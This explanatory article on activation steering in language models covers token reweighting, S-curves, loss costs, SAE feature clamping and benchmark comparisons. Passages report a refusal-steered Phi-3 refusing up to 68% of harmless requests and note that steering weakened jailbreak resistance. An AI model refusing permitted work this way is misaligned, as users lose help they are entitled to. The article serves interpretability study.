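Training can set each h freely, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume that it makes the model's probabilities exactly equal to the frequencies in its data. This is realistic for such a small problem. In one test run, the training loss reached 1.3318, against a theoretical minimum of 1.3317. They acknowledge that their assumptions about concepts are less realistic, because real contexts mix concepts and an abstract concept rarely corresponds to a fixed list of words.

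### Steering reweights the tokens

The steering vector v is a difference of means between contexts with the concept and contexts without it. The logits are a linear function of h, so adding αv to h adds α times the difference between the average logits of the two sets. In a perfectly trained model, a token's logit is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that is the same for all tokens, and softmax cancels that constant. After steering, the logit of token z is therefore log p(z) + αM(z), again up to a constant. Here p(z) is the token's unsteered probability in the current context, and

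M(z) = average of log p(z | c) over contexts c with the concept − average over contexts without it

Exponentiating gives the new probability:

p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · exp(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over all tokens z′. The paper calls M(z) the token's log-odds. It is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for every other token. If a token is three times as likely in contexts with the concept as in contexts without it, M(z) is log 3, or about 1.1. Each extra unit of α then triples that token's weight relative to a token with an M of zero.

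When all the contexts without the concept come from a single opposite concept, the formula implies that steering one of them with α = 1 changes the probability of each target token from b_z to a_z and that of each opposite token from a_z to b_z. The output is then exactly what the model would produce for a context that has the concept. Any larger coefficient shifts the balance between the two concepts further than any context in the training data did.

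### Why most tokens rise and then fall

Suppose that the next token can be A, an ordinary word, B, a word linked to the concept, or C, a rarer word with a stronger link. Their unsteered probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their values of M are 0, 2 and 3. At α = 1, the weights are 0.90, 0.09 · e² ≈ 0.67 and 0.01 · e³ ≈ 0.20. Dividing by their total, 1.77, gives the second column of numbers in this table:

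| Coefficient α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A (M = 0) | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Token B (M = 2) | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Token C (M = 3) | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| B and C together | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Average M | 0.21 | 1.09 | 2.23 | 2.67 | 2.94 |

Token B peaks at 0.52 when α is about 1.7, although steering favours it throughout. The reason is that the probabilities have to add up to 1, so B gains only while its M is above the average, weighted by the current probabilities. In symbols, the rate of change is

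dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) · (M(z) − average M)

Steering raises the average because it moves probability towards tokens with a high M. The average passes B's value of 2 at α ≈ 1.7, and above that α, B loses probability to C.

The same argument applies to any vocabulary. As α increases from very negative to very positive, the average M rises from the lowest value of any token to the highest, passing each value in between exactly once. Every token with an intermediate M therefore has a single peak. Only the tokens with the highest M rise throughout, and only those with the lowest M never rise at all but fall throughout. Tokens outside the target concept always peak before the tokens inside it, some of them at a negative α.

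Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that this leaves a "sweet spot", where tokens from other concepts have faded but several target tokens still share the probability. In the example, B and C are almost equally likely at α = 2. At α = 5, C has 94% of the probability, and a model with these probabilities at every step would write the same word again and again. This happens even though the matrix that turns h into logits works the same way at every α and the example has no later layers that an unusual input could disrupt. Repetition alone is therefore weak evidence that steering has pushed a real model's activations into a region that its later layers cannot handle.

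### The concept as a whole follows an S-curve

Although the probability of B rises and then falls, the combined probability of B and C only rises, slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off near 1. In general, the log-odds of the whole target concept (the logarithm of the ratio between its probability and the probability of everything else) grow at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. This difference is always positive. If it were constant, the probability would follow an exact logistic function. In practice it varies with α, which stretches or compresses the S-shaped curve.

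Other concepts lose probability in the end. If all of a concept's tokens have a lower M than every token outside it, the concept declines steadily. A concept that contains neither the highest nor the lowest M fades to zero at both extremes. (The paper's prose describes this last case as a return to the unsteered value, but its formula gives zero.)

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* derives the same S-shape differently, by assuming that steering adds a fixed amount per unit of coefficient to the log-odds of a concept and that examples in the prompt add a separate amount. Llama-3.1-8B read up to 128 examples, then answered yes-or-no questions about whether it would make statements typical of five personas, such as a psychopathic one. The formula's predictions for coefficients left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual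 probabilities. This held for coefficients between −3 and 3 for three of the personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. With larger coefficients, the effect stopped growing steadily. Because the two amounts add up, a prompt that already favours the concept moves the S-curve towards smaller coefficients, as Braun and colleagues saw when their prompts also asked for the sentiment.

The S-curve is consistent with the inverted U that Bas and Novak found, because the two measure different things. The simplified model adds up the probabilities of the concept's tokens, whether or not they form a sentence, while Bas and Novak's judge scored whole answers.

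### Why small interventions cost little

Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure overall quality with cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next in a text. It is the loss that language models learn to minimize. Near α = 0, steering raises it by approximately

½ · α² · V

where V is the variance of M over the possible next tokens, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because the unsteered model already has the lowest possible loss, and a curve is flat at its minimum.

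In the example, V is 0.41. Steering with α = 0.1 raises the loss by 0.002, and doubling α to 0.2 raises it by 0.009, about four times as much. The concept's probability responds much sooner, rising from 10% to 14.5% by α = 0.2. A small coefficient therefore has a visible effect on the concept while barely raising the loss, which fits the experiments in which a trait grew noticeably before the text got worse. The trade-off worsens as α grows, because the loss rises faster and faster while the concept's probability approaches its ceiling.

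The quadratic rule holds only for small α. At large α, the loss in the simplified model grows linearly, by about 2.8 per unit of α in the example. In a real transformer, normalization puts an upper limit on the loss.

### What normalization changes at very large coefficients

In a real transformer, the final residual stream vector after steering is

h + αv + R(α)

where h is the unsteered vector at the steered layer and R(α) is everything that later layers add. Each of those layers normalizes its input, so the amount it adds stays bounded however large α becomes. The term αv keeps growing and eventually dwarfs the other two. The model then normalizes the sum once more before it computes the logits, which removes the length and leaves only the direction of v. As α grows, the logits approach

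W · norm(v)

where norm is the final normalization and W is the matrix that turns the result into logits. The prompt no longer appears in the formula. At that point the model predicts the same next token whatever the user wrote.

Prompts become hard to tell apart well before this limit. Suppose two prompts produce activations of equal length, at right angles to each other and to v. Adding a multiple of v as long as each activation raises the cosine similarity between them from 0 to 0.5. A multiple three times as long raises it to 0.9, and one ten times as long raises it to 0.99.

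The loss levels off once the predictions stop changing. The logits also stay finite, so several tokens can keep a share of the probability at very large α, whereas in the simplified model the tokens with the highest M end up with all of it.

The limit applies only at positions that receive the vector. Activation Addition adds the vector only at the front of the prompt, so the limit does not apply at the later positions, where the model makes its predictions.

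Normalization can also interfere with steering vectors at ordinary strengths. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors to improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mathematical reasoning and found that vectors at layers 23 and 24 did worse than those at neighbouring layers. Inserting the layer-24 vector just after layer 25's input normalization, rather than before it, largely closed the gap.

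### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked the predictions on 11 models, from a one-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, and on 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. For each steering vector, they used 500 generated texts with the concept and 500 without it. They added the vector to every token of the prompt at one layer, usually a middle one.

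A test of the prediction about single tokens raised α to 200 and tracked the eight tokens that were most likely at that point. Most of the eight rose, peaked and fell, and a few kept rising. The most likely tokens usually suited the concept, such as "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy or "horrifying" and "murderous" for evil. The same pattern appeared with steering vectors made from only ten texts per set. But this choice of tokens leaves out any that peaked early and had become unlikely by α = 200, so the plots test the prediction on only part of the vocabulary.

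For the S-curve, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every coefficient and used Gemma 3 12B to judge whether each completion expressed the concept. The instructions were lenient, so a single related word was enough even if the text made no sense. This scoring is close to the quantity in the theory and is the kind least likely to show a decline at large α. Even so, they report in the appendix only that the S-shape appeared more often than not. Easy concepts such as joy gave cleaner curves than lying did. Results were erratic at early layers and less consistent in Llama 2 than in the other models.

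Some curves rose, dipped and rose again. In some of these cases, a punctuation mark such as a dash or a full stop became the most likely token over a range of coefficients, and the output degenerated before the concept words took over. The simplified model allows one token to dominate over such a range, but it doesn't explain why that token would be punctuation. Another dip came from scoring errors. When Gemma 3 1B was steered toward evil, the first rise came largely from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil. Giving the judge stricter instructions with examples removed most of that rise.

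The theory also fails to predict which tokens dominate at large α when the vector is added at a middle layer. Those tokens generally did not have the highest M, though they did when the vector was added at the final layer. This makes sense because the simplified model has no layers after the steered vector, so it resembles steering at the end of a transformer.

The predictions about loss matched the results best. On a million tokens of web text, the loss was U-shaped around α = 0 and flat at large α across the models. MMLU accuracy also fell as the steering coefficient for evil grew.

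### Does steering always make a model worse?

The paper concludes that "steering necessarily degrades global performance". This is correct for the simplified model, because its predictions already match the data and can't be improved. Steering doesn't necessarily degrade the global performance of a model that makes mistakes.

Suppose that the correct next-token frequencies differ from the model's probabilities. Repeating the derivation with the correct frequencies gives the loss a slope at α = 0:

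average M under the model's probabilities − average M under the correct frequencies

If the correct tokens have a higher average M than the model's predictions, the slope is negative and a small positive coefficient reduces the loss. Suppose B is always the correct token in the three-token example. The loss is 2.41 without steering, 0.66 at α = 1.7 and 2.86 at α = 5. The best coefficient is well above zero, but overshooting it far enough makes the loss higher than it is without steering.

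Experiments that use steering to correct errors show the same rise and fall. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) steered a model to answer from a supplied text on 137 questions. The share of answers that followed the text rose from 46.7% without steering to 58.4% at α = 30, then fell to 56.2% at α = 40. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. At α = 20, steering improved the answers to 10.2% of the questions and made none worse. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B on commonsense questions and school mathematics rose with the coefficient and began to fall at large values such as 0.5, the highest tested.

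Steering can also lower the loss on text. Turner and colleagues added a wedding vector to GPT-2-XL with a coefficient of 1 and measured how well the model predicted sentences from 300,000 web documents, half of them about weddings. Predictions improved on sentences related to weddings and stayed about the same on the others. This result is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the average over the model's training text. Selecting documents that mention weddings gives the experimenter information that the model may lack at the start of a sentence, and adding the steering vector gives the model some of that information.

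Average loss on general text is therefore a reasonable measure of side effects, but it cannot show whether steering has helped with the task.

### Other causes of the collapse

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a different explanation for the collapse. Activations on ordinary text, they suggest, stay close to a limited region, and the rest of the model decodes an activation less reliably the further it lies from that region. They measured the probabilities of two answers to the same question, one expressing the concept and one expressing its opposite. The log-odds between the answers give the model's "preference", and their combined probability gives its "utility", or ability to produce a suitable answer at all.

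In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, preference at first changed in proportion to the coefficient, then levelled off. Utility was highest when the coefficient was near zero and declined in both directions before levelling off. Xu and colleagues fitted both curves with a formula in which reliability decays with distance from the region, and it explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings.

The close fit only modestly supports the proposed explanation. The formula for preference has up to nine adjustable numbers, including the position of the region and the speed of the decay, so it can fit many smooth curves. Normalization alone would also make both curves level off, since adding a very large vector gives the same output for every prompt. To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers would need to measure how far activations are from the ordinary region and test whether that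 distance predicts damage at a fixed intervention size.

Steering also does damage through attention, which the simplified model leaves out. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B through its queries, the vectors that determine how much a token attends to earlier ones. As the strength grew, the model attended much less to important tokens, and its general performance fell quickly. A modified method, designed to leave attention to those tokens unchanged, kept performance stable over the whole range of strengths and lost only a little of the steering effect. If the damage had come from reweighting the vocabulary, it would have appeared with both methods. Some of the usual damage is therefore avoidable, at least when steering acts on queries.

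### A two-step rule for choosing α

Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose choosing the coefficient in two steps. The first is to find α*, the largest value before the model clearly degenerates, for example because a few tokens take nearly all the probability or the output hardly depends on the prompt. The second is to look between 0 and α* for the coefficient that brings out the concept most while keeping the damage within a set limit, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy. They present this as a way to narrow the search, which is still necessary.

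If the concept follows a clean S-curve, the best coefficient is the largest one that the budget allows. For small interventions, the quadratic rule then means that a budget four times as large allows a coefficient only twice as large. In real models the effect has dips and peaks, so a smaller coefficient may work better, and the second step has to search the range within the budget. A budget based on cross-entropy on web text would also probably miss the weakened resistance to jailbreaks that Goyal and Daumé found, because ordinary web text contains few such attacks.

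*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) used a ceiling like α* to compare steering in ordinary chat with steering in agents that use tools. When Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B toward refusal, the agent's response was close to 1 at a coefficient of 30 and close to 0 at 43, after the text had become incoherent. A curve fitted to these results put the midpoint of the response at 37, beyond the collapse, and Pinto excluded it from his conclusions.

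In the models that passed the check, the midpoint often still differed between the two settings. For refusal, it moved from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 in the agent for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 33 to 21 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The simplified model predicts some movement because its S-curve depends on the probabilities before steering, which differ between contexts. A coefficient chosen in chat can therefore be too weak for one agent and unnecessarily strong for another.

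## Do multiples of a feature's highest observed activation give good strengths?

Multiples of a feature's highest observed activation give a reasonable range to search, but no single multiple works for all features and models. Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with SAE features set to as much as ten times their highest observed activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, a comparable feature worked best at about twice its maximum, and ten times its maximum would have added a vector three times as long as the model's activation vector. Some features don't produce the intended behaviour at any strength.

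### How Anthropic set the strength

For each token, Templeton and colleagues first ran the SAE on the middle-layer activation x. This gave an approximate reconstruction, SAE(x), and an error, e = x − SAE(x). They changed one feature in the reconstruction from its current activation f to a chosen value c, added the error back unchanged, and passed the result to the later layers:

x′ = SAE(x) + (c − f) d + e = x + (c − f) d

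Here d is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. They did this at every token of every input.

They kept the error because the SAE's reconstruction is imperfect. It explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error. Passing on the reconstruction alone would change the model's output even without steering. With the error added back, setting c equal to f leaves the output unchanged.

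They expressed c as a multiple of the feature's highest activation over the SAE's training data. A negative multiple subtracts the direction instead of adding it. The top of the range is a natural reference point because features are easiest to interpret there. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features and judged the texts with strong activations highly consistent with the feature's description. Weak activations were less specific. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature seemed to respond weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

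| Feature | Clamped to | Effect in the published example |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 × maximum | Claude described itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 × maximum | Claude mentioned a bridge when it otherwise would not have |
| Errors in code | 3 × maximum | Claude predicted an error message for correct code |
| Errors in code | −5 × maximum | Claude predicted what faulty code would have printed without the bug |
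| Addition in code | 5 × maximum | Claude treated a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as addition and answered 3 |

Templeton and colleagues report that interesting results typically required values outside a feature's observed range. The size needed varied by feature. They typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the observed maximum, but did not measure how often a given multiple worked. At about ±100 times the maximum, the model usually produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

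They suspect that steering needs such large values because it changes only one feature, while ordinary text often activates several related features together. Suppose that five related features normally contribute equally to the signal that later layers respond to. Setting one of them to its maximum would supply a fifth of that signal, and supplying all of it would take five times the maximum.

They also compared features with difference-of-means vectors made from a handful of examples for each of seven concepts, tuning each vector's scale by hand to the nearest 0.1. Two vectors steered about as well as the features, but the other five gave no useful result at any scale they tried. The comparison favours features, because feature steering had already worked for all seven concepts. Still, it suggests that tuning the strength can't make up for a poor direction.

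### A test on 2,000 concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, used the same unit on a much larger scale. They steered the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from automatically written descriptions of SAE features. They multiplied each feature's direction by a steering factor and by the feature's highest recorded activation, which they took from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. They then added the result to the model's activations instead of clamping.

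They tried 14 factors for each concept. The factors they list for a later clamping test range from 0.4 to 100. At each factor, the model answered 10 instructions in up to 128 tokens each. GPT-4o mini scored every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for relating to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero. They used five of the instructions to choose the best factor and the other five to calculate the reported score. Each concept therefore had its own factor for every steering method.

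| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request in the prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, adding | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, clamping | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.088 |

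Even with a factor chosen for each concept, steering with SAE features scored far below asking for the concept in the prompt. As the factor increased, the instruction score fell steadily for every method. The concept score rose and then fell at each model's earlier layer, but rose more or less throughout at the later layer. The rise at later layers fits the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, which resembles steering near the output. The judge was also told to ignore grammar and coherence when scoring the concept, which makes such a rise more likely.

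Wu and colleagues also replaced the maximum from Neuronpedia with one measured on their own data. The average score fell from 0.165 to 0.152, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. This is unsurprising because they chose the factor afterwards, so if the recorded maximum is half as large, the best factor is twice as large. An inaccurate maximum matters much more to someone who uses a fixed multiple.

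### The Eiffel Tower in Llama

In May 2024, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet steered with its Golden Gate Bridge feature. A 2025 experiment tried to reproduce the effect in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the Eiffel Tower in place of the bridge. The experimenters used an SAE feature at layer 15 of 32 with a highest recorded activation of 4.77. Residual norms in this model are roughly equal to the layer number, so the norm at layer 15 was about 15.

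They first tried coefficients by hand. At 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. But when they asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect, and at 11 the model clearly mentioned the tower.

They then swept the coefficient over 50 instructions, using Wu and colleagues' three scores with gpt-oss as the judge. At low coefficients, the model behaved normally and did not mention the tower. At around half the residual norm, the concept score rose, and the instruction and fluency scores dropped abruptly. At higher coefficients, the concept score fell too, as the model repeated the letter E.

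The best coefficient was about twice the observed maximum of 4.77 and roughly half the residual norm of 15. Both descriptions are approximate, since twice 4.77 is 0.64 times 15. Only coefficients close to the best one gave good overall scores. On 400 instructions, the steered model scored 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency, with an average harmonic mean of 0.44. An unsteered model with a system prompt telling it to mention the tower in every answer scored 1.67.

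The experimenters then clamped the feature instead of adding to it, which raised the concept score without harming the other two. They also improved fluency by lowering the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens less random, and mildly penalizing repeated tokens. Wu and colleagues had deliberately left out repetition penalties to reflect normal use, so their scores include damage that such a penalty would have reduced.

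The table below shows multiples of this feature's maximum as shares of the residual norm. The last column assumes the feature is inactive before steering and its direction is perpendicular to the rest of the activation.

| Multiple of the maximum | Added length | Relative to a norm of 15 | Strength of the original content after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 0.32 | 95% |
| 2 | 9.5 | 0.64 | 84% |
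| 5 | 23.9 | 1.6 | 53% |
| 10 | 47.7 | 3.2 | 30% |

Anthropic set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed activation. In Llama, the same multiple would be more than three times the norm. Coefficients above 20 almost always produced gibberish in the hand tests.

### Why did ten times the maximum work in Claude?

The bridge feature's maximum may have been a smaller share of the residual norm in Claude than the Eiffel Tower feature's maximum was in Llama, where it was 32%. If the share in Claude was 5%, ten times the maximum would be half the norm, about the same relative size as the best setting in Llama. Outsiders can't check this because, after the rescaling that Templeton and colleagues applied, the typical norm depends on the number of entries per token, and they did not disclose the model's size. The maximum could have been small because their largest SAE, with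 34 million features, divided each activation among many narrow ones, but this is a guess.

SAE training also pushes the recorded maximum down. The training loss adds 5 for every unit of feature activation to the squared error of the reconstruction. Suppose that an activation extends a distance a along one feature's direction and no other feature overlaps with it. The best feature activation f then minimizes

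(a − f)² + 5f

which gives f = a − 2.5. A recorded maximum of 10 would correspond to a true extent of 12.5. This justifies going somewhat above the maximum, but it can't account for a factor of ten unless the maximum is very small.

Claude 3 Sonnet is also probably much larger than Llama 3.1 8B, and Braun and colleagues found that steering damaged the text of larger models less. The two projects also applied different standards, since Templeton and colleagues published individual successes while the Llama experiment averaged scores over hundreds of instructions. A model that claims to be a bridge is a striking example even if it handles many ordinary requests badly. In Anthropic's later bias evaluation, accuracy fell sharply when the steering factor was outside the range −5 to 5. If those factors are also multiples of the maximum activation, steering at ten times the maximum probably damaged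 Claude too.

The absence of related features could explain why Anthropic needed large values, but not why Claude tolerated them. If this explanation is right, steering several related features together should work better than steering one. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that combining features with similar representations improves steering. But in the Eiffel Tower experiment, steering eight features from four layers worked only marginally better than steering one, even though an automatic search tuned a separate strength for each.

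That result is weak evidence against the explanation. The experimenters kept only features that referred unambiguously to the Eiffel Tower and discarded those for Paris, towers and famous landmarks, which were the related features Templeton and colleagues had in mind. The experimenters suggest that the eight remaining features may have been near-duplicates. The noisy search may also have missed the best combination.

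Comparisons between steering one feature and steering several also have to account for the total size of the intervention. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steering a nearly perpendicular set of directions in Gemma with the same coefficient as a single direction made the intervention 72% larger, because the sum of the directions was that much longer than one direction.

### Clamping or adding?

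Clamping worked better than adding a constant in the Eiffel Tower experiment, but Wu and colleagues found that it roughly halved the average score. In principle, the two methods differ only at tokens where the feature is already active, but steering can make such tokens more common. Once a steered model starts writing about the Eiffel Tower, its own words can activate the feature, so adding a constant pushes later tokens further than the first ones, which clamping prevents.

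*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) steers by adding rather than clamping because the same clamped value can weaken a feature in contexts where it is naturally strong and strengthen it where it is weak.

This drawback doesn't explain the low scores in Wu and colleagues' experiment. They also tested a version of clamping that could only raise a feature's activation, and its average score was 0.090, compared with 0.088 for ordinary clamping. They also noticed that, oddly, small clamping values had much the same effect as large ones, raising the concept score and lowering the instruction score.

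One possible cause is that their code, like their printed formula for clamping, calculates the feature's current value without the SAE's activation function, which would set weak and negative responses to zero. A token with a raw response of −30 and a target of 10 would then receive a push of 40 instead of 10. Even a small target could therefore produce a large intervention, with or without the rule against lowering the feature. The formula alone isn't enough to confirm that the code worked this way.

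The gap between clamping and adding was also smaller in the larger model. At the later layer of the 9B model, clamping scored 0.120 and adding scored 0.140. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply to the benchmark, uses clamping and reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The Eiffel Tower result comes from one feature at one coefficient. Clamping is therefore worth testing, but the evidence doesn't show that it is generally better.

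### Choosing features by their effect on the output

A feature that is active on text about a concept doesn't necessarily make the model write about that concept. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measures whether a feature has this effect using an "output score", which needs no examples of the concept.

They first convert the feature's direction straight into token scores, skipping all later layers, and take the 20 tokens with the highest scores. Next, they run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the feature strongly amplified. Among the 20 tokens, they find the one that the steered model ranks highest and calculate

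(1 − r/|V|) · p

where r is the token's rank, |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is this quantity minus its value without steering, which is close to zero for a neutral prompt.

In Gemma 2, high output scores occurred mainly in the last third of the layers. A feature at layer 8 responded to the word "primary" but had an output score near zero. Steering with it had no clear effect at a moderate strength, and at a high strength the model repeated "school", as it might after the word "primary". A feature for hair at layer 22 had an output score of 0.81. At the best strength for this feature, the model continued "She saw a" into a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair, but when the strength was too high it produced "hair hair hair".

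Arad and colleagues then repeated the benchmark on the 9B model and left out features with low output scores:

| SAE features included | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in the repeat by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

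They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, measured against the original benchmark scores. Compared with their own unfiltered results, the strictest filter in the table raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the total gain appeared before any filtering.

The repeat differed from the original in several ways that could have raised the scores. Arad and colleagues used different instructions and a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also averaged each of the three scores over the test instructions before taking the harmonic mean, whereas Wu and colleagues describe taking a harmonic mean for each answer. If one answer scores 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, and another scores 0, 2 and 1, each answer has a harmonic mean of 0, so the average is also 0. Averaging first gives 1 for each of the three scores,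 and so a harmonic mean of 1. This order can therefore give a nonzero score to a method even if none of its answers both includes the concept and follows the instruction.

Filtering also limits the average to concepts whose features passed, while the benchmark's scores for other methods cover the full set. We would have to score the other methods on the same reduced set to know whether the SAE features had caught up.

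A separate test gives better evidence that the filter finds steerable features. Arad and colleagues sampled features at random and counted how many of each feature's 20 tokens appeared in short steered texts. The average rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4 when they kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The test is partly circular because the same 20 tokens define both the output score and success, although the test counts them across whole passages, while the score comes from a single prediction.

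They also measured strength in a different unit, multiplying the steering factor by the activation of whichever feature was strongest on the prompt rather than by the steered feature's own maximum. The gain from filtering therefore doesn't depend on using each feature's own maximum as the unit.

### How much is the strength to blame?

In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) separated the two causes more cleanly by comparing directions at their best strengths. They had noticed that steering with a feature can activate quite different features in the text the model writes. One feature was active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", but steering with it made the model write the digits of years, which makes sense because a year often comes next.

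They therefore built steering vectors from measured effects. They steered Gemma 2 2B with 50,000 SAE directions, ran an SAE on the resulting texts, and recorded how much each feature's average activation changed. They then fitted a linear function that predicts these changes from the steering vector. To target a feature, they took the direction with the largest predicted increase in that feature and subtracted a second direction to offset changes that occurred whatever vector they used.

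They steered toward nine topics, including weddings, anger and London. GPT-4o mini rated behaviour and coherence, and the final score is the product of the two, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the average scores at the best strength for each topic:

| Model | SAE feature | Difference of means | Vector built from measured effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.129 | 0.217 | 0.360 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.338 |

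Each method used its best strength, so the gap between them comes from the directions. The clearest case is London. In the 2B model, the SAE feature scored 0.006 and never made the model mention the city, even at high strengths, while the new vector scored 0.538. Strength still mattered for the new vector, which worked well at a coefficient of 100, but above 160 the texts were almost all about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London.

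Even with a good feature, the usable range can be narrow. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, clamped a refusal feature in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini to fixed values instead of multiples of its maximum. These were their results on two benchmarks:

| Clamped value | Harmful requests refused (Wild Guard) | Harmless requests refused (Wild Guard) | MMLU accuracy |
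|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58% | 6% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 41% | 59% |
| 12 | 96% | 68% | 36% |

The step from 10 to 12 lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points. Refusals don't explain the loss, because the steered model refused none of the benchmark's questions.

A 20% change in strength can therefore matter a lot, but the factors Wu and colleagues list are 25% to 100% apart. For features with a narrow range, the best strength could have fallen between two factors. They also chose each factor using only five coarsely scored answers, so some choices were probably poor. Both problems would lower the scores of SAE features, but they would affect the other steering methods too.

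These results suggest that steering fails mainly because of the feature, not the strength. Wu and colleagues chose a factor for each concept and still got low scores, and in the London case no strength helped. But the two causes overlap. Arad and colleagues measure the output score at one fixed, large factor, so a feature that needs an even larger one would fail their filter. None of these experiments combines features chosen by their effect with a fine search over strengths, so we don't know exactly how much each cause contributes.

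A feature's maximum activation is an unreliable guide to steering strength because it measures how strongly text activates the feature, while the right strength depends on how strongly the feature affects later layers. Two features with the same maximum can therefore need very different coefficients. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that features with many close neighbours among the SAE's directions reached a refusal threshold at a much smaller coefficient than isolated features. Researchers can measure how crowded a feature's neighbourhood is from the SAE's weights before steering.

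*Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) replaces the maximum with the mean of all nonzero feature activations on a set of reference prompts. If a strength of 10 works in a model where this mean is 2, the starting strength in a model where it is 6 would be 30. Because it uses one mean for the whole model, this method corrects for differences between SAEs but not between features.

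For their 50,000 training directions, Chalnev and colleagues increased each coefficient until steering raised the model's cross-entropy loss by 0.5. This gives small coefficients to directions that disturb the model strongly and large ones to directions that have little effect on the later layers. The method takes extra runs of the model for every direction, and it equalizes the damage from steering rather than the benefit. For the nine topics, they still tried a range of strengths.

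## Can the intervention be set so that the activation lands in its usual range?

A researcher can set an activation's projection on the steering vector to any value, including one that is common in ordinary text. This often does less damage than adding a constant, especially over long outputs. But it guarantees a normal value only in that direction, and a normal value is sometimes too weak to change the behaviour.

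### Setting the projection instead of adding to it

Clamping sets the projection on a unit-length steering vector v̂ to a target t:

h → h + (t − v̂ · h) v̂

Everything at right angles to v̂ stays as it was, and the target can come from measured projections.

Take the earlier invented example, in which projections average 2 on ordinary text and 14 on text about the concept. The table follows two tokens, one that starts at the ordinary average and one that already expresses the concept strongly:

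| Starting projection | After adding 12 | After setting to 14 | After raising to at least 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 32 | 14 | 20 |

All three rules have the same effect on the first token. On the second token, adding overshoots, setting weakens a concept that was already present, and the one-sided rule changes nothing.

Setting the projection gives every token the same value, whereas adding 12 to each token's projection shifts the whole distribution but keeps its spread. In real text about a concept, the projection varies from token to token, so a long run of tokens at exactly 14 is unusual even though 14 is a common value for a single token.

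The target also has to include the baseline. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) writes the rule as h + αv − (v̂ · h) v̂, where v is the unscaled steering vector, which sets the projection to α‖v‖. If v is a difference of means, α = 1 sets the projection to 12, the gap between the averages, rather than 14. The error is small here, but if the two averages were 50 and 62, the same setting would set every token's projection to 12, far below both.

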